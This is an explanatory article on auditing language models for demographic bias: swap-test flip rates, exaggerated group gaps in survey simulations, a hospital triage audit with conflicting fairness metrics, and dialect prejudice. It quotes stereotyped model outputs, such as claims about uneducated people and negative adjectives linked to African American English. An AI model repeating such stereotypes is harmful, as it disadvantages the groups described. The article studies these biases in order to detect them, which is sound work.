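On the matched claims, Mistral-7B never changed its answer when the education label changed, but its explanations regularly mentioned education. Borah and colleagues searched the models' outputs on these claims for mentions of the attribute, and in the larger dataset they found education in all 36 of Mistral-7B's outputs. In one, the model wrote that a person without a completed education was "less likely to have the knowledge or ability to make an informed judgment". In another, it wrote that someone who had completed their education would be less likely to believe such a sensational claim.

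These outputs probably come from the same cases that produced the zero flip rate, because both sets of figures fit 36 education cases. The figures for gender match less well. Borah and colleagues searched 54 outputs, but the flip rates imply about 168 pairs, perhaps because those rates also include the smaller dataset.

An explanation can mention a person's attribute without stereotyping them, and because the prompt described the person by a single attribute, any explanation of their views was likely to refer to it. But some of the explanations are plainly stereotyped, and they could coexist with a flip rate of zero in several ways. The model may have chosen its answer from the claim alone and then produced a reason to suit the persona. The label may have changed the probability of each answer without changing which was likelier, as gender did in Yang and colleagues' biographies. Or different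 stereotypes may have supported the same answer, with the educated person seen as too sensible to believe the claim and the uneducated person as too poorly informed to judge it.

The zero does tell a tester that education rarely or never decided the answer in these cases. It can't show that the model holds no generalisation about people who left school early, since the model wrote one down. Nor do the explanations show that the generalisation caused the answer. (Other studies have examined reasoning text more systematically.)

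A low flip rate is also weak evidence that a model predicts accurately. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B both rarely flipped, but Mistral-7B predicted about 70% of the human judgments in the larger dataset, while Qwen2.5-14B predicted 96%.

### Training the flips away

Borah and colleagues then added components to three language models and trained them in two steps, leaving the language models themselves unchanged. First they trained a small component to predict how a demographic group's answers to 126 World Values Survey questions are distributed. Then they froze that component and trained a classifier to predict what a person believes from the component's output and the claim.

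Removing or perturbing a "shortcut feature" then changed none of the predictions with Llama or Mistral, and at most 0.8% with Qwen. Training that also adjusted the language model left flip rates of 1.7% to 3.2% on data from the original two studies, and 11% for Qwen on data from a later study.

This result is promising, but the 33.3% and zero flip rates aren't directly comparable, because Borah and colleagues measured the later rates on their general evaluation data and described the edit differently. The probabilities also changed when the answers didn't. With Qwen on the later study's data, the average change in probability was 4.3 percentage points, while the flip rate was zero.

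Demographic information still reaches the classifier through the frozen component, which supplies the beliefs it associates with the person's group. This indirect influence is one reason Borah and colleagues warn that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee fairness. They also caution that a flip doesn't prove stereotyping, and that even the matched claims may not capture how group membership affects belief in the real world.

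### When the stereotype has a kernel of truth

If groups do differ, a model can correctly predict which group scores higher but misjudge the size of the difference. People often make this error. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) asked 2,212 Americans to answer a questionnaire about moral values as themselves, as a typical liberal, or as a typical conservative. Participants correctly guessed the direction of the differences between liberals and conservatives but exaggerated their size.

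*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applies a formula for this kind of exaggeration to language models. Let R be the real average answer among Republicans and D the real average among Democrats. The believed average for Republicans is

(1 + γ)R − γD

where γ measures the exaggeration. Suppose R is 5 and D is 3 on a seven-point scale. If γ is 0, the belief is accurate. If γ is 0.25, the believed average for Republicans is 5.5 and, by the same rule, the believed average for Democrats is 2.5. The gap has grown from 2 points to 3. In general, the believed gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one. When the real gap is zero, the believed gap is also zero whatever the value of γ, so the formula describes stereotypes that have what psychologists call a kernel of truth.

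To use this idea in a swap test, a tester needs human answers to the same questions.

### An audit against 263 employees

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) uses a 2020 survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their attitudes to change at work, their engagement and their performance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees, one at a time, and had each model fill out the questionnaire as that person. They then changed only one field of the profile (gender, managerial role or education) and ran the model again.

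For each of 12 scores that summarise the answers, they calculated

shift = average change after the swap ÷ standard deviation of the score among the 263 humans

The human group difference can be expressed in the same unit. The table averages the size of both over the 12 scores:

| Field swapped | Average model shift | Range across models | Human difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.49 | 0.18–0.98 | 0.46 |
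| Education | 0.33 | 0.14–0.64 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.01–0.15 | 0.11 |

For role and education, the models' shifts went in the same direction as the human differences in more than 99% of combinations of model and score, and were no larger on average. The human gender differences were not statistically significant on any score, and the models' gender shifts went in the same direction as those differences only about half the time.

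A tester who wants to know whether a model exaggerates needs to measure the shift in human standard deviations. Another common measure divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, so it is larger when the changes are more consistent. If a swap lowers every score by between 0.04 and 0.06 points on a five-point scale, this measure will be very large even though the effect is tiny. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest value of any model for gender on this measure, 0.40, but its shift was only 0.10 human standard deviations.

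Individual models also varied widely around the average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shifted by 0.98 after a role swap, about twice the human difference. Its score for helpful behaviour beyond a person's core duties shifted by 1.38, while managers and other employees differed by 0.64 on the same score. Across all models, the role shift was larger than the human difference on 52% of the scores.

The human figures are imprecise. Only 15 respondents had just a secondary education, so the margin of error on each education difference is at least half a standard deviation. None of the 12 education differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The sample had about 200 women and 63 men, which gives a margin of nearly 0.3 standard deviations for gender. The data don't support the models' gender shifts, but the sample was too small to detect a real difference of 0.06.

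Managers may differ from other employees in age, sector and years of service, and these differences may explain some of their higher engagement. The 0.46 gap between real managers and other employees includes any such effects, but the swap changes only the role, so it is closer to what Plečko and Bareinboim call a direct effect. If age and experience account for part of the gap, an accurate model should shift by less than 0.46, and a shift of 0.49 would be an exaggeration. A fairer comparison would first adjust the human gap for the other fields in the profile.

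### Accurate averages with too little variation

A model can also get the average difference between groups right and still overstate how much the label predicts, if the people it simulates within each group are too alike. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, the median model's answers varied 0.47 times as much as humans' answers on questions about engagement, and 0.55 times as much on questions about performance.

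Statisticians measure how informative a label is with η² (eta squared), the share of all variation in the answers that lies between groups. It is 0 if the groups have the same average and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer and the groups differ. For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by d, and whose members vary with standard deviation s,

η² = d² ÷ (d² + 4s²)

If the gap is 0.46 and the spread is 1, roughly the human figures for role, the role label explains 5% of the variation in answers. If the spread halves and the gap stays the same, the label explains 17%, over three times as much, even though the averages are just as accurate.

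Several studies have found that simulated people vary less than real people. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), the standard deviation of simulated answers to World Values Survey questions was only 23% to 24% of that of real answers. The exception was the question of homosexuality, a contested subject in Singapore, for which the figure was about two-thirds or more. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) counted the demographic subgroups in which over 95% of people gave the same answer about abortion. These made up 40% of subgroups in a US election survey and 80% in simulations by GPT-4 and a large Llama model.

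### Exaggerated gaps in survey simulations

Chen and colleagues directly compared η² in real and simulated answers, using four models, ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. Each model received real respondents' demographic profiles and predicted their answers. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers about confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% in the real answers and 60% to 69% in the simulated ones.

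They also looked at the largest gap between groups on each question. In the World Values Survey, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government should provide for everyone. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's simulated answers, the gap was 74 points. The median model gap was 1.3 to 4.1 times the human one on the US questions and 2.0 to 4.7 times on the international ones. Larger models were generally no better, and Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

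Some of this may be an effect of small samples. Chen and colleagues took the human figures from the full surveys but simulated only about 100 respondents per question, and small groups differ by chance. If political views had no influence on the simulated answers, η² for seven political categories and 100 respondents would still average

(7 − 1) ÷ (100 − 1) ≈ 6%

The median excess on the US questions was between 3 and 10 percentage points, so chance could explain a good part of it. The highest and lowest of several small groups also tend to be far apart by chance, so the typical inflation factors are probably too high. But chance can't explain a figure of 67%, or a gap of 74 points (95% interval 60 to 86).

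Asking for a single answer per person may also contribute. A model that tries to be right as often as possible should then give each group's most common answer, which erases all variation within the group. Borah and colleagues' prompts simplified groups in the same way, describing each group's beliefs by its most common survey answers. Compared with the full spread of survey answers, using only the most common ones raised the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.04 to 0.25 between older and younger people, and from 0.008 to 0.12 between women and men.

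This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Sonnet exaggerated about as much when Chen and colleagues asked it for probabilities. The exaggeration also did not come with better predictions of individuals. On the US questions, no model predicted individuals better than a simple table of the usual answers from people with the same demographics. On the international questions, the table was right 39% of the time, and the models were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table when giving single answers.

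The errors differ by group. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies, while those for non-Western societies, especially in the Middle East, were stereotyped. *SimBench* (2025) found that models simulate specific demographic groups less well than general populations. The drop was smaller for gender and age than for some other attributes. The benchmark tested groups on questions where human groups differ most, so the drop may be smaller on other questions.

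### Differences that people do not have

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) studied a case where there was almost no real difference between groups to exaggerate. They showed people abstract paintings and inkblots and asked which objects, concepts and feelings came to mind. Other participants predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or Democrats, would answer. Two models did both tasks, answering as if they were a group member in one and predicting the group's answers in the other.

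A language model then tried to tell from the words alone which group each answer belonged to. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, these were the results for Republicans and Democrats:

| | Own answers, or answers as a persona | Predictions about the group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64% | 79% |

People's own answers did not differ by party, but the answers they predicted for each party did. GPT-4o mini's predictions separated the parties far more sharply than people's did, and had little to do with what people had seen in the pictures. Zhao and colleagues call this stereotype hallucination. The kernel-of-truth formula can't produce it, because the formula multiplies a real difference between groups and here there was none.

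The same model showed almost no political difference when the prompt told it to be a Republican or a Democrat. A swap test would therefore have found little political difference with persona prompts but a large one with questions about the groups. However, both models gave clearly different answers when told to be an introvert or an extrovert.

Two features of the experiment probably enlarged the contrast. The prompt for predicting a group's answers began by falsely stating that research had found significant differences between the groups. Also, each set of human answers came from hundreds of people, while the model answers came from repeated runs of the same prompt, so the model answers were likely to be more alike and easier to sort.

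Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a participant's answers to three pictures, without any demographic label, and had it predict their answer to a fourth. Its predictions for people in different groups were nearly as similar as its predictions for people in the same group, which is the correct pattern. But the predictions were still much more alike than real people's answers.

Evidence about an individual can reduce stereotyping without eliminating it. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) used 150 invented people to test how often 12 models infer more about a user than the evidence supports. The rate was 44.8% for people who fit common stereotypes and 37.0% for people who defied them, and every model had a higher rate for the first group. Stereotyped inferences accounted for 12.7 percentage points of the first rate and 7.6 of the second, so the models made some even about people who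 defied the stereotypes.

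## A hospital triage audit in which flip rate and other fairness measures disagree

If a model's rating of an emergency patient depends on gender, gender can affect how long the patient waits for treatment. In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews applied several fairness measures to the same triage ratings, and the measures rank the models quite differently.

The audit turned each record of an emergency visit to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019 into a short case. Each case listed the patient's age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, pain score and medications, plus an invented first name, because the hospital's data contains no names. In one swap, a 59-year-old woman called Keisha with abdominal pain and rapid breathing became a 59-year-old man called DeShawn with the same symptoms. Models rated each case on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not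 urgent).

Five models rated every case at temperature zero, with four styles of prompt:

- The baseline prompt asked for a level and a brief justification.
- The step-by-step prompt asked the model to work through the complaint, the vital signs and the likely need for resources before giving a level.
- The fairness prompt told the model to ignore age, gender, race and name.
- The blind prompt left out the patient's name, age and gender.

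### What the audit measured

Besides the flip rate, Young and Matthews report a directional ratio:

directional ratio = pairs that rate the woman as less urgent ÷ pairs that rate the man as less urgent

A ratio of 1 means the flips are balanced. The audit calls the patient with the less urgent rating "undertriaged", but a flip doesn't show which rating was wrong. When the woman's rating is less urgent, for example, the man's may have been too urgent.

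The demographic parity difference compares how often women and men get one of the two most urgent levels:

parity difference = |share of women rated 1 or 2 − share of men rated 1 or 2|

The calibration gap measures whether a level means the same thing for both genders. For each level, Young and Matthews looked up how many of the women and men with that rating were admitted, transferred or recorded as dead in the real hospital data. The gap is the largest difference between women and men at any level.

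Before running the models, the auditors decided to accept a parity difference below 5 percentage points and a calibration gap below 3. They would attribute a flip rate below 5% to random variation and treat one above 15% as systematic bias.

These are the results for the baseline prompt, with the differences in percentage points:

| Model | Flip rate | Directional ratio | Net shift | Parity difference | Calibration gap |
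|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 against women | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 against women | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 against women | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.5 against men | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 1.8 against men | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The net shift follows from the flip rate f and the directional ratio r:

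net shift against women = f × (r − 1) ÷ (r + 1)

### More flips, less bias in one direction

NVIDIA's Nemotron flipped more than three times as often as DeepSeek and was the only model above the 15% threshold for systematic bias. But DeepSeek's ratings disadvantaged women more overall than Nemotron's disadvantaged men.

The flip counts explain why. DeepSeek flipped on about 1,120 of the 9,346 pairs, roughly 765 times against the woman and 355 times against the man. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the two counts would typically differ by about 33, but they differ by about 410. Nemotron flipped on about 4,090 pairs, roughly 1,960 times against the woman and 2,130 times against the man. That difference of 170 is larger than the 64 or so that chance would typically produce, but small compared with the total number of flips.

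The parity difference for Nemotron is low because flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average. DeepSeek's parity difference, 2.4 points, is also well within the accepted range. It is smaller than the net shift because it excludes flips that don't cross the line between levels 2 and 3, such as a patient rated 4 as a woman and 3 as a man.

A model that picked one of the five levels at random for every patient would have a parity difference and a calibration gap close to zero and a directional ratio close to 1, but it would flip on 80% of pairs. Nemotron's ratings weren't random, but they weren't very informative. The hospital had admitted 17% of the patients whom Nemotron rated as not urgent at all, compared with 4% or 5% for Gemini. Since Nemotron's figure was 17% for both women and men, this failure doesn't affect its calibration gap.

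### How a biased model can be well calibrated

DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women, yet it tied with Gemini for the lowest calibration gap. An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a model rates 1,000 patients, first labelled as men and then as women. With the male label, it puts 500 patients at level 2 and 500 at level 3. The hospital admitted 58% of the level 2 patients and 43% of the level 3 patients, which is close to the actual rates for DeepSeek. With the female label, the model moves 44 borderline patients from level 2 to level 3. The hospital admitted half of them.

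| | Labelled as men | Labelled as women |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 500 patients, 58.0% admitted | 456 patients, 58.8% admitted |
| Level 3 | 500 patients, 43.0% admitted | 544 patients, 43.6% admitted |

The model rated 44 patients less urgent when they were labeled female, a net shift of 4.4 points, but the calibration gap is only 0.8 points. Borderline patients are not very different from the others at either level, so moving them between levels hardly changes the admission rates. In this example, the model would have to downgrade about 136 women per 1,000 before the gap reached the 3-point threshold.

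Calibration also depends on the outcome the tester chooses. If doctors admitted women less readily than equally sick men, a model that underrated how sick women were could look well calibrated against admissions. Young and Matthews similarly note that the triage levels hospital staff assigned may contain gender bias.

### What Chouldechova's theorem adds

Young and Matthews describe DeepSeek's combination of a low calibration gap and strong directional bias as a "Chouldechova-style dissociation". The name refers to a theorem about risk scores in criminal justice. ProPublica had examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high risk. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

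Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, and why a tool with the property Northpointe described would have unequal error rates. For any group,

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.

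In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% for both groups. The formula then gives an FPR of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can have the same PPV, FNR and FPR for both, except in extreme cases such as perfect prediction.

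The theorem concerns groups of different people. It has no term for the rating the same person would get under another label, so it does not imply DeepSeek's result. In swapped pairs, each patient appears once as a woman and once as a man, with the same real outcome. The two groups therefore have the same admission rate, and the conflict in the theorem arises only when those rates differ. A model that ignored names and gender, and always gave the same answer to the same prompt, would have no flips, no parity difference and no calibration gap across these pairs.

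Young and Matthews acknowledge that the theorem is not about individual pairs, and say they use its name only for a family of similar results. Their practical conclusion, that a hospital that checked only calibration would miss DeepSeek's bias, holds without the theorem. The theorem could still matter once a hospital used such a model on its actual patients, because women and men may have different admission rates. If they did, and an urgent rating meant the same chance of admission for both, the model's error rates for women and men would have to differ.

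### Chest pain and older women

The bias was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 of these pairs and the man less urgent in 10, a ratio of 9.10. Gemini's ratio was 4.83. Young and Matthews had expected the largest gaps in chest pain and psychiatric cases, but the psychiatric ratios were only 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini.

The audit sampled cases evenly across eight types of complaint. If about an eighth of the pairs were chest pain, DeepSeek's 101 flips in those pairs give a flip rate of about 9%, below its overall rate of 12%. The net shift against women would be about 7 points, compared with 4.4 overall. A tester who ranked complaints by flip rate could therefore miss the one where the model disadvantages women most.

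Age showed a similar pattern. Gemini's flip rate was highest for patients aged 18 to 44, at 13.4%, but those flips went slightly against men. For patients aged 65 and over, the flip rate was 10.9% and the ratio was 2.13, a net shift of about 4 points against women. Young and Matthews cite the reverse pattern in human medicine. Among people in hospital with heart attacks, women under 50 died at more than twice the rate of men the same age, and the gap closed in old age.

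We can't assume that language models generally treat young women fairly. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three newer models the same neurological symptoms, including a persistent headache and blurred vision, and varied the patient's age and gender. Young women got less urgent recommendations than men of the same age. Wong ran each version 30 times per model, so random variation is a less likely explanation than it would be with single answers, but the study tested only one set of symptoms.

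### A flip rate without meaning

With the step-by-step prompt, Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1, although hospital staff had put only about 17% of them there. Its agreement with the staff, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.598 to 0.006. The fairness measures did not reflect this drop. The flip rate was 11.6%, almost the same as with the baseline prompt, and both the directional ratio (1.00) and the parity difference (0.2 points) improved.

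Young and Matthews say that the flip rate is uninformative when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. In this case it is also close to what chance would produce. A model that ignored the patient and chose level 1 with 93% probability would flip on at least 2 × 0.93 × 0.07, or 13%, of pairs. The flip rates of 11.7% and 11.6% therefore come from two quite different models, one that distinguishes between patients but sometimes responds to the swap and one that hardly distinguishes between patients at all.

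They attribute the collapse to the reasoning itself, suggesting that a model that lists risk factors one by one treats each as a reason for more urgency. The collapse may instead come from an error in extracting the answers. The prompt contained a numbered list of steps, and answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. If an answer ran out of space before the final level, the software that extracted the level could have picked up the "1" from the start of the list. Reading a sample of the answers would show which explanation is right.

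The directional ratio is also misleading on its own. In DeepSeek's answers to the same prompt, the ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, but the net shift against women nearly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points, because the flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%.

### Flips between identical prompts

For the blind prompt, Young and Matthews deleted the whole line with the patient's name, age and gender. They also replaced any remaining gendered pronouns with "they" or "their". Only the complaint, vital signs, history and medications remained, and the swap had left those unchanged. The blinded Keisha and the blinded DeShawn are the same text. The model therefore answered the same prompt twice, and any flips are noise. (The editing could have missed an occasional pronoun, but that could explain only a few flips.)

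| Model | Flip rate with name and gender swapped | Flip rate with blind prompts | Directional ratio with blind prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.22 (0.71–2.20) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.99 (0.82–1.18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 1.00 (0.89–1.13) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.93 (0.84–1.04) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.99 (0.94–1.04) |

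The directional ratios support this reading. Noise should favour neither version of a pair, and all five intervals include 1.

A model can't respond to a difference in gender between two prompts that don't mention gender, so the rise in Nemotron's flip rate under the blind prompt means that its answers became less consistent. Young and Matthews instead treat the blind prompt as a way to reduce bias, and conclude that it worked well for Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano, left DeepSeek's flip rate unchanged, and made matters worse for Mistral and Nemotron.

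Young and Matthews also describe all five baseline flip rates as "exceeding stochastic variation". Their direct evidence is a test in which Gemini rated 500 cases twice and 2 of the 499 usable pairs differed, a noise floor of 0.4%. That figure can't be applied to models that gave different answers to identical prompts 12% to 64% of the time. They acknowledge that they haven't repeated the test on the other four models.

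The conclusion holds for Gemini. Its noise was about half a percent in both the repeated test and the blind prompts, so most of its 11.7% flip rate is a response to the changed name and gender. For Mistral and Nemotron, the flip rates don't show that gender had any effect. Nemotron's small net shift against men is some evidence of an effect, but much weaker than the evidence for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's flip rate was no higher with the gender swap than with identical prompts. But with the swap, its flips went against women more than twice as often as against men, while with identical prompts they went against each equally often. We would expect this pattern from a modest bias in a noisy model. Bellibatlu and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no decisions, a real effect raises the flip rate only by the square of its size, so a small effect barely changes it.

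The blind prompts are an imperfect substitute for rerunning the full ones. Age matters in triage, so removing it may leave more patients on the border between two levels. Nemotron's agreement with hospital staff fell from 0.436 to 0.208 on the blind prompts. Its noise floor on the full prompts is therefore probably lower than 63.5%, though only a rerun would give the actual figure. The floor can't be much higher than 43.8%, because a swap can't on average cause fewer flips than the noise in the two versions.

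### Why temperature zero did not prevent noise

At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most likely next token, but rounding errors in the calculations depend on the hardware and on how many requests are processed at once. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this across 12 combinations of hardware and workload. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics contest varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%, and almost all of the variation disappeared when the calculations used more precise numbers. Models that reason at length before answering varied more than others.

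This may help explain the results for Nemotron and DeepSeek. Young and Matthews list all five models as non-reasoning and ran these two through Ollama Cloud. But NVIDIA (2026) describes Nemotron as producing a reasoning trace before its answer unless the user turns this off. According to Ollama's documentation page *Thinking*, reasoning is also on by default for models that support it, including DeepSeek-V3.1. Young and Matthews don't report the setting, but if they left the defaults in place, both models may have reasoned before every rating. That wouldn't explain Mistral's 13.5%, however.

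Their later paper, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, published six months after the triage audit, is stricter about noise. They write that testers must measure a model's instability before interpreting a difference as bias, and they recommend testing each configuration that a hospital would use. In a table of earlier audits, Bellibatlu and colleagues list EQUITRIAGE among those without a noise floor for the same cases and decisions.

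The same problem affects the fairness prompt, which raised the flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews suggest that telling a model to ignore demographics may draw its attention to them. Without a noise floor for this prompt, the extra flips could equally mean that the longer instruction made the ratings less stable. Mistral's flips were almost balanced, with a ratio of 1.05, which fits either explanation. GPT-4.1-Nano's ratio was 0.80, a net shift of about 4 points against men, and noise wouldn't move ratings so consistently in one direction. For Gemini, the prompt reduced the net shift from 1.7 to about 0.6 points while the flip rate stayed at 11.7%, so a tester who looked only at flips would have seen no benefit.

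### Separating the name from the gender

To find out whether names or gender words caused the bias, Young and Matthews changed them one at a time for the two models that disadvantaged women. In one version they changed only the gender, so a woman named Keisha became a man named Keisha. In another they changed only the name, to one typical of the same race and gender, so Keisha became Aaliyah. They then compared each model's rating of the edited case with its rating of the original.

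| Edit | DeepSeek: flip rate | DeepSeek: ratio | Gemini: flip rate | Gemini: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |
| Name and gender removed, age kept | 12.9% | 1.25 | 18.0% | 0.95 |

For DeepSeek, the name-only edit serves as a placebo. It caused nearly as many flips as the full swap, but equally many in each direction. Changing only the gender produced a net shift of about 2.4 points against women, and changing the name to match as well produced a shift of 4.4. Gender words alone therefore put women at a disadvantage, and a matching name seems to increase the effect.

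Oddly, replacing one Black woman's name with another caused more flips in Gemini's ratings than changing both the name and the gender. Young and Matthews suggest that a name that matches the patient's gender stabilises the ratings, and that the bias against women arises only from the combination of name and gender.

A change of provider may be the simpler explanation. The original ratings came from Ollama Cloud, but Young and Matthews ran the edited Gemini cases through a different service, OpenRouter, so each comparison changes both the prompt and the service. Three quite different edits all had flip rates between 18% and 19%, as one would expect if most of the flips had a shared cause. DeepSeek stayed on Ollama Cloud throughout, and its flip rates show no such jump. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of open-weight models, found that a model's name isn't enough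 to predict how it will behave, because providers run the same model with different settings. Gemini isn't an open-weight model, but two services could still send it requests with different defaults.

The 0.4% noise floor doesn't rule this out, because both of its runs went through OpenRouter. Young and Matthews caution that the Gemini results come from different services, but still treat them as evidence about names and gender. They may already have the data to check how often the two services give different ratings for the same prompt, by comparing the ratings from the repeated test with Ollama Cloud's ratings of the same 500 cases. A rate near 18% would mean the names explain little, while a rate near zero would support their account.

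The last row of the table raises a separate problem, because Young and Matthews draw a conclusion about age from two ratios that come from different comparisons. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25 when they removed name and gender but kept age, and 1.00 when they removed age as well, so they conclude that age carries some of the remaining bias. But the 1.00 compares two blinded prompts with each other, while the 1.25 compares a blinded prompt with the original, which still states the patient's name and gender. The imbalance could simply be the effect of removing those. The two versions of a patient always have the same age, so two prompts that kept age but not name or gender would be identical, and any flips between them would be noise.

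## Unequal outcomes that explicit swaps do not detect

A tester who changes "Race: Black" to "Race: White" leaves the rest of the prompt as it was, including any signs of the person's dialect, college or neighbourhood. These can act as proxies, which means they suggest a person's group without naming it. A model that responds to a proxy can treat two groups unequally and still pass every swap of the label.

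The size of the resulting gap depends on how strongly the model responds and on how unevenly the groups share the feature:

gap between groups = e × (a − b)

Here e is the feature's effect on the chance of a good outcome, and a and b are the shares of the two groups that have it. The formula assumes that the effect is the same in both groups and that the groups are otherwise alike. If writing in a certain dialect lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by 20 percentage points, and 40% of one group but 5% of another write that way, the gap is 7 points, even if changing the race stated on every application would not alter any decision.

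### Judging people by their dialect

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. In "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", for example, "be" means that this happens regularly. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used such sentences to test whether language models judge people by dialect when the prompt doesn't mention race.

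They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and say what they think of the speakers. Their material was 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because people who speak differently often write about different things. Each tweet went into a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and they recorded the probability of various adjectives coming next. For each adjective, the comparison comes down to

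association with the dialect = average of ln(p₁ ÷ p₂)

where p₁ is the adjective's probability after the African American English version and p₂ its probability after the standard one. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after one tweet and 0.2% after its translation, that pair contributes ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models by changing the dialect of a text without naming the speaker's race. The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt asked about African Americans by name, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The researchers also compared the results with studies of Americans' stereotypes that began in 1933. The models' associations with the dialect agreed best with the 1933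 answers and were even less favourable.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports how models decided invented trials when given only a tweet by the defendant. The models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already found guilty of first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English tweets and 22.8% with standard English tweets. The models also linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

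These percentages show a consistent direction, but they don't estimate what would happen in real trials, because no court would decide a case on an unrelated tweet. Tests with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with deliberately garbled text suggest that bad spelling or unfamiliar grammar in general doesn't explain the pattern.

Training may make the problem harder to notice. One difference between GPT-3 and the newer GPT-3.5 is that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on human feedback about its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' top adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who tested only explicit labels would have concluded that the training had largely solved the problem.

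### Newer models and other kinds of English

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini on the same 2,019 pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. Nearly all the differences favoured standard English, but most were small or moderate. The largest were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and the smallest was for determination.

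Whether a tweet is articulate is partly a judgement about its language, so a model that equates articulate writing with standard grammar will rate the dialect lower without assuming anything about the writer's character. Determination is a trait of the person, and the models' ratings for it hardly differed between the dialects. The results are therefore weaker evidence of prejudice against speakers than the adjectives in Hofmann and colleagues' study, though a low score for articulation could still lose someone a job.

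Kondapally and colleagues also tried telling the models which dialect each tweet was in. When the models compared two tweets directly, the label widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. This is compatible with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models responded more favorably when race was explicit, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues showed the dialect and named it.

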